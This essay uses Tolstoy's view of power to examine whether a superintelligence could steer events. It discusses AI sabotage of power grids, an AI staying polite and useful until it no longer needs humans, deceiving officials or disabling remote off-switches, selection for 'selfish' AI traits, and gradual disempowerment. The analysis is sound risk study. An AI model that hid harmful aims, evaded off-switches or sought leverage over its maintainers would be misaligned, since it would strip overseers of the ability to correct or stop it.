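On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and switched off about 30 substations, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. No employee of the companies had to agree to this. Crews restored power by driving to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand, which took up to six hours.

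Running a system requires cooperation from many more people than disrupting it does, because a system works only when all its essential parts do. A power station needs people to keep replacing its parts, but a saboteur can stop it by disabling one essential part that has no spare.

An AI could therefore gain the power to disrupt infrastructure long before it could run any. Whether disruption would count as steering depends on what the AI wanted. If it wanted to prevent an election or kill a great many people, sabotage might be enough, and Tolstoy's premise about consent gives no reason to expect such aims to fail. If it wanted factories to make something new, cutting off their electricity would not help. It could threaten to cut the power unless people did as it asked, but then it would need their consent again, as Hercules would with the farmer.

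An AI that sabotaged infrastructure would also endanger itself. Data centres draw power from the same grids as everyone else, and their backup generators have fuel for perhaps a day or two. An AI that wrecked the grid before it could repair one would probably shut itself down soon afterwards. A cautious superintelligence therefore has a strong reason to keep civilisation working while it still depends on it, but this reason doesn't apply to an AI that does not care whether it survives, or to a human group that uses AI to attack another country's grid.

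People can exploit the same asymmetry. A few technicians can disconnect a data centre that thousands of people built, even if the software inside it is cleverer than they are. But they need to know which data centre to disconnect, and an AI with copies in twenty countries could lose several without much harm.

### What full automation would not remove

Even if machines could eventually do every job in the table, as well as all the mining, chipmaking and repair behind it, they would still break down. Lee gives the example of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. In an army of 600,000 such robots, about 86,000 would fail every day. If one robot could repair another in two hours, about 7,000 repair robots working around the clock could keep up, little more than 1 per cent of the force. The difficulty would be supplying 86,000 new motors a day to wherever the robots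 had stopped, whereas a human soldier's cut finger heals without new parts.

Supplies would have to come from many places, and other people might control them. A mine in Chile, for example, needs workers or machines on site. Governments already treat robots as a strategic good. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that the United States had moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, although China builds many of the robot bodies that Google's software might run on. An AI that needed no human workers could still have to get a foreign government's permission to buy what it lacked, or take it by force.

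Physical processes would also take time. Napoleon's army needed nearly twelve weeks to get from the Niemen to Moscow. Lorries could make the trip in two days, but a silicon wafer still takes about three months to go through a chip factory, and a container ship takes about five weeks to sail from Shanghai to Rotterdam. Forethought expects advanced AI to do a month's or even a year's thinking in one day. Such a mind would find better processes than these, but it would still spend most of any campaign waiting for things to arrive, and its opponents could use that time too.

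Opponents would be the biggest remaining obstacle. Tolstoy praises the Russian peasants who burned their hay in 1812 instead of selling it to the French for a good price. The transmission lines, fuel depots and cooling pipes that machines depend on are just as easy to damage. Other countries would also have automated weapons and AI systems to direct them. With an army of machines, a superintelligence would not need the consent of its own soldiers, but it would still have to predict and overcome people who were trying to stop it, and who might randomise or conceal their plans.

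### While people still maintain the machines

Tolstoy's premise about consent applies best to the years before any of this is possible, when AI is already very capable but people still keep it running. Estimates of how long that period will last differ widely. Cotra and Lee discuss when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and their machines could keep growing in number even if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance in the next 20.

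Building enough robots would probably take some years. Cotra believes that manufacturers already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, the total built would pass 10 million after ten years and 100 million after fourteen. If it doubled every six months, the total would reach 10 million in about five and a half years. These estimates leave out robots that wear out, specialised machines that would do many of the jobs more cheaply, and the possibility, which Cotra takes seriously, that a superintelligence would invent tiny self-replicating machines and skip humanoid robots.

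In the meantime, the people who maintain AI could refuse to continue. Tens of millions of miners, electricians and engineers could stop every data centre, but they have no way of deciding to do so together. If their numbers fell to a few thousand essential specialists, they could agree on it much more easily, but they would also be easier to bribe or threaten. Cotra points out that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number who are coerced or willing to defect could be enough to keep it going. Lee doubts that the number could fall that low without much better robots, because the remaining jobs, such as climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables, are scattered worldwide.

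AI could weaken the workers' position well before robots replaced them. Cotra and Lee can both imagine an AI directing unskilled people through cameras and earpieces, and Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. Anyone who could follow instructions could then do a striking technician's job, so the technician would be as replaceable as one of Napoleon's corporals. Lee hopes that people would not put up with being directed this way.

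Governments could preserve some people's power to refuse. Forethought recommends that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that armies should buy them from several independent suppliers. Large groups of autonomous weapons might need the approval of several officials before they acted, and each weapon could have a remote off-switch that does not rely on the AI's judgement. Forethought also wants the systems themselves to refuse illegal orders. These measures would let officials, or the systems themselves, block an attack as Arkhipov did. But they were designed to stop human plotters, and a superintelligence acting for itself would look for ways to deceive the officials or disable the switch.

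All of this assumes that people would see a reason to refuse. The soldiers in Petrograd mutinied after officers had ordered them to fire on a crowd. A technician replacing a fan in a data centre gets no such warning, and an AI that means harm needs the fan as much as one that does not. An AI that planned to act against people would do best to remain useful and polite until it no longer needed them. To stop it, they would have to withhold their work while the AI still seemed harmless, and most would lose their wages.

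## Whether a superintelligence would itself be bound by circumstances

Tolstoy's premise about consent would not apply to a superintelligence that needed nobody's work, but he also argues that the person at the top is not free. He writes in Book Nine that "a king is history's slave". The higher people stand on the social ladder, he argues, the more people they are connected with and the more evident it is that their every act is inevitable. According to Tolstoy, Napoleon was surer than ever in 1812 that everything depended on him, yet he had never been so tightly bound by inevitable laws. A superintelligence that talked to a billion people would have more connections than any king, so by this reasoning it would be even less free.

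### What makes a king a slave

Tolstoy's remark could mean that rulers have to satisfy a great many people. It could mean that only people who suit the circumstances become rulers and stay in power. Or it could mean that earlier causes fix everything anyone does, a view called determinism.

Tolstoy believes in some form of determinism, since he writes that every act of a great man is "predestined from eternity". But if earlier causes fix all acts, they fix a shepherd's as firmly as a king's, however few people the shepherd knows. Tolstoy's wording allows for this, because he writes only that the king's predestination is more *evident*. Perhaps the causes of a king's decisions are easier to see because so many people wrote down what happened around him. Determinism therefore can't show that a superintelligence would be less free than a shepherd.

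Determinism leaves effective action possible. A completely deterministic chess program, which always plays the same move in the same position, can still beat every human opponent. It reliably brings about the result it was built to achieve, which is all that steering requires. Similarly, if earlier causes made it inevitable that Napoleon's army would cross the Niemen, they did so partly by making Napoleon order the crossing.

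Kings depend on other people to keep their position in a way that shepherds do not. According to the memoirs of the Austrian minister Metternich, Napoleon told him in June 1813 that kings born to the throne could lose twenty battles and still go home to their capitals. Napoleon said he could not, because he was a soldier who had risen by winning, and his rule would end when people stopped fearing him.

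But connections give a ruler options as well as limits. Even if nine in ten of the things an emperor could do would get him deposed, the rest may still include far more than a shepherd could ever do. A superintelligence with a billion customers would be in a similar position, and it would have to satisfy fewer of them as machines took over their work.

Tolstoy says people also have an individual life, which is "the more free the more abstract its interests". By that measure, a superintelligence would be freer when proving theorems than when running a country.

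Selection is harder to escape, because it happens before a ruler makes any decisions. France in the 1790s was at war with most of Europe and rewarded generals who won. If Napoleon had disliked fighting, he would probably have remained an obscure officer, and some other general might have taken power. But selection limits who gets power more than it limits what they do with it. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the Soviet Communist Party as a reliable official, became its leader in 1985, and then loosened its hold on the country. He could not control the result. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had broken up, which he had tried to prevent, and he had lost his office.

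### Selection among AI systems

A superintelligence would also have a history of selection. Companies train today's leading models on human writing, adjust them to do what users and customers reward, and replace them when a competitor's model does better. Patel's automated firms, which outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, would be under the same pressure. Only an agent that depends on nothing, like Tolstoy's Deity, would have no such history.

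Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that people who study the dangers of AI pay too much attention to the last step before a disaster, such as a malicious user or a faulty system. They proposed also looking at the "structure" of a situation, meaning the incentives everyone in it faces. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off. They wrote that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same.

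Their main example is a self-driving Uber car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that braking too often would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. A more cautious engineer might have left the brake on, but would have faced the same pressure and might have lost the job to someone who gave in to it.

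This is close to Tolstoy's view of kings, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe think people can change incentives by acting together, through regulation and liability law within a country and treaties between countries. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as a case where this worked.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gave the argument an evolutionary form. Natural selection operates on anything that competes and varies, and species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage. Hendrycks concluded that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits, and that humanity could lose control of its future if those agents are also more intelligent than people.

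The process can start with a small share of systems that have a slight advantage. Suppose that 1 per cent of AI systems have some trait that earns them 10 per cent more copies than the others each time companies update their software. Systems with the trait will make up half of the total after about 48 updates and 99 per cent after about 96, or eight years if companies update every month. This can happen even if none of the systems wants to spread and nobody intends the result.

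*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also uses "selfish" in a special sense, for any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps engineers build a more intelligent but less well understood model counts as selfish, even if it only did what the engineers asked. Selection for selfishness in this sense is quite plausible, but it doesn't show that AIs will come to want power.

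Which traits spread depends on who does the selecting. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs*, Boudry compares AI to domestic animals rather than wild ones. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and could select AIs for helpfulness in the same way, even during a fierce commercial race. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive or sycophantic rather than domineering. On this view, the danger is that AI will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme.

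The comparison with dogs seems right for now. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the most obvious selection pressure on today's most powerful systems is training, and people choose what the training rewards. But people often choose badly. Customers who prefer the more flattering of two assistants are selecting for flattery, whether or not they mean to, and a company that refuses to supply it may lose those customers.

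Breeding also works only while the breeder controls it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that AI systems play a growing part in designing their successors, although people will at first decide which lineages get computing power. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) considers a later stage, in which AI systems can sustain their growth without human help. Selection can then eventually eliminate the traits that made them serve people. Human control can hold this back, but once that control ends, selection again favours the behaviours that spread fastest.

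Selection might even work against people who try to keep control. Anyone who rewards only helpful AIs does all the extra work but shares the benefit with everyone else, so people who do not make the effort do better.

### One dominant system or several rivals

How far a superintelligence could resist these pressures would depend greatly on whether it had rivals. If it had none, it could ignore its customers, waste half its resources, or wait a century before acting, and nobody could take advantage. It would be freer than any human ruler has been, because human rulers have always had to worry about neighbours, heirs and generals.

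A superintelligence's aims would still come from the process that made it. If it was trained to please people, it might go on pleasing them long after it had to, just as a well-fed cat goes on hunting. It might be able to rewrite its aims, but it would use its existing aims to decide whether to change them and how. If its copies competed for chips, selection might also continue among them, and those that took more than their share would multiply. Something similar happens in the human body, which has to suppress cancers even though its cells have nearly identical genes.

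If there were several rival superintelligences, each would be at a disadvantage if it departed from what competition rewarded. Suppose two of them start with equal resources. One grows by 10 per cent a month, while the other uses some of its resources to keep people safe and grows by 8 per cent. After five years, the careful one has a third of the other's resources. It could survive at that size in an ordinary market, and might do well if customers valued its caution, but it would probably lose a war.

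Military planners already expect to face this choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, as saying that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If each side reasons this way and cannot be sure what the other is doing, both may end up with weapons that neither wanted. *Human empowerment in an AI society* describes this as a trap in which all the competitors lose power at once.

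Rival superintelligences might be better than governments at getting out of such traps, because they could see the danger earlier and draft more precise agreements. But in the discussion *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a participant who speaks for the work being discussed doubts that even AIs that faithfully represented their owners could always do this. If several countries in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might race to make threats they could not take back. The participant thinks it is an open question whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent.

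Tolstoy's remark about kings would apply much better to one of several evenly matched superintelligences than to one that dominated the world. Each rival might be brilliant at carrying out its plans, but competition might still leave it little choice about which plans to pursue.

### Harm that nobody steers

If competition stopped any superintelligence from steering events, the outcome could still be disastrous. By Tolstoy's account nobody steered the invasion of 1812, and it killed hundreds of thousands of people. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the First World War as another possible case. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a war. Yet many of the decisions behind the war were defensive, and the railways worked as intended.

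*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI could cause a catastrophe in this way. It begins by observing that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and states need them. About 60 per cent of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The paper argues that this dependence on millions of people, which Tolstoy saw as a king's weakness, is the main reason institutions treat them tolerably well.

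If AI systems did the work more cheaply, the dependence would end gradually. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that did not. Wages would fall, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with automated police and soldiers, could neglect its citizens, as one funded by oil can. In the milder version, people remain comfortable but lose their say in what happens. In the worst version, they can no longer afford food and land because AI-run businesses outbid them.

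All of this can happen without an AI planning it, as long as managers, ministers and customers keep choosing what is best for them at the time. Kulveit and colleagues cite the argument, made in research on competition between states, that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that harmful systems have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs, because they depended on people to run them. The invasion of 1812, for example, failed partly because soldiers and horses had to eat. An economy run by machines might lack this limit, since it could keep working while people went hungry.

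*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI, which pursues aims its owners did not intend, or leave a few people with enormous power. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of the machines, who by default are human. The heads of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and these leaders are few enough to reach an agreement. The post guesses that the disempowerment of everyone by AI that works as intended is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

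A reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if people were starving while the economy built gold statues for AI gods, a politician could surely win an election by promising to stop building them. The reader asks for a plausible story in which shareholders, voters and corrupt politicians all lose out, and can't think of one.

*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reply by one of the paper's authors, argues that people keep moving the problem from one institution to another. When someone points out that workers will lose their income, others answer that the state will redistribute money. When asked why a state that no longer needs its citizens would do that, they point to democratic culture, but that culture itself needs protection from the state or the market. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all these institutions would be losing their need for people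 at the same time. The reply also gives a reason to doubt that a superintelligent adviser would be loyal to its user, which is that a large company or a government would have built it, under pressures that weaker AI had already changed.

People who formally hold power can also lose the ability to use it. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he does not decide how much they collect or how the government spends it. But kings noticed they were losing that power, and Parliament had to fight a civil war against Charles I, whom it beheaded in 1649. Presidents and chief executives would presumably notice too, and they would have AI to help them resist.

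*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also tries to build the strongest case for the theory. It imagines about twenty leading AI companies, fierce competition, and people who adopt ideologies that justify whatever keeps them competitive. These people come to prefer AIs that play down the danger, and they dismiss warnings as attacks. The post describes this scenario as more convincing than expected, though still less worrying than an AI that seeks power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests how the process might begin in the workplace. If teams of people and AI are more efficient than people alone, competition will favour them even if their work reflects human values less well.

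Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that such scenarios treat technology as the only thing that acts, while society slides towards disaster and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička expects people to organise, strike, form attachments to AI or turn against it, and countries to respond differently. People will also react to what they expect AI to do. These reactions make any single predicted path less likely, and Tolstoy would have approved of the attention to millions of separate reactions. But this is not an argument that things will go well, since Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI, as well as the AI itself, may cause some of the most serious disruption.

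*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues overrate how well today's institutions serve people. If so, people have less to lose than Kulveit and colleagues assume, but they also have weaker institutions to protect what they have.

The critics are probably right that a few people would keep control in most versions of this story, as long as their AI systems did what they wanted. But that would do little for everyone else. A farmer who could no longer afford land would be just as badly off whether the buyer was a billionaire's company or one that no human controlled.

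The best reason for optimism is that the process would be slow. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that people could deal with problems as they appeared, with help from AI, whereas a sudden seizure of power might leave no time. People would not have to predict the problems, but they would need to keep some means of correcting them, such as votes that changed policy, strikes that stopped production, or the ability to switch machines off. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment could take these means away.

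Even if no one can steer events, humans could still be in danger. A superintelligence could not choose a catastrophe in advance and reliably bring it about, but a catastrophe could still result from many companies, governments and machines acting for their own reasons. People would also find it harder to prevent, because prevention requires steering too. A government that tried would, like Napoleon, know too little and depend on millions of unwilling people.
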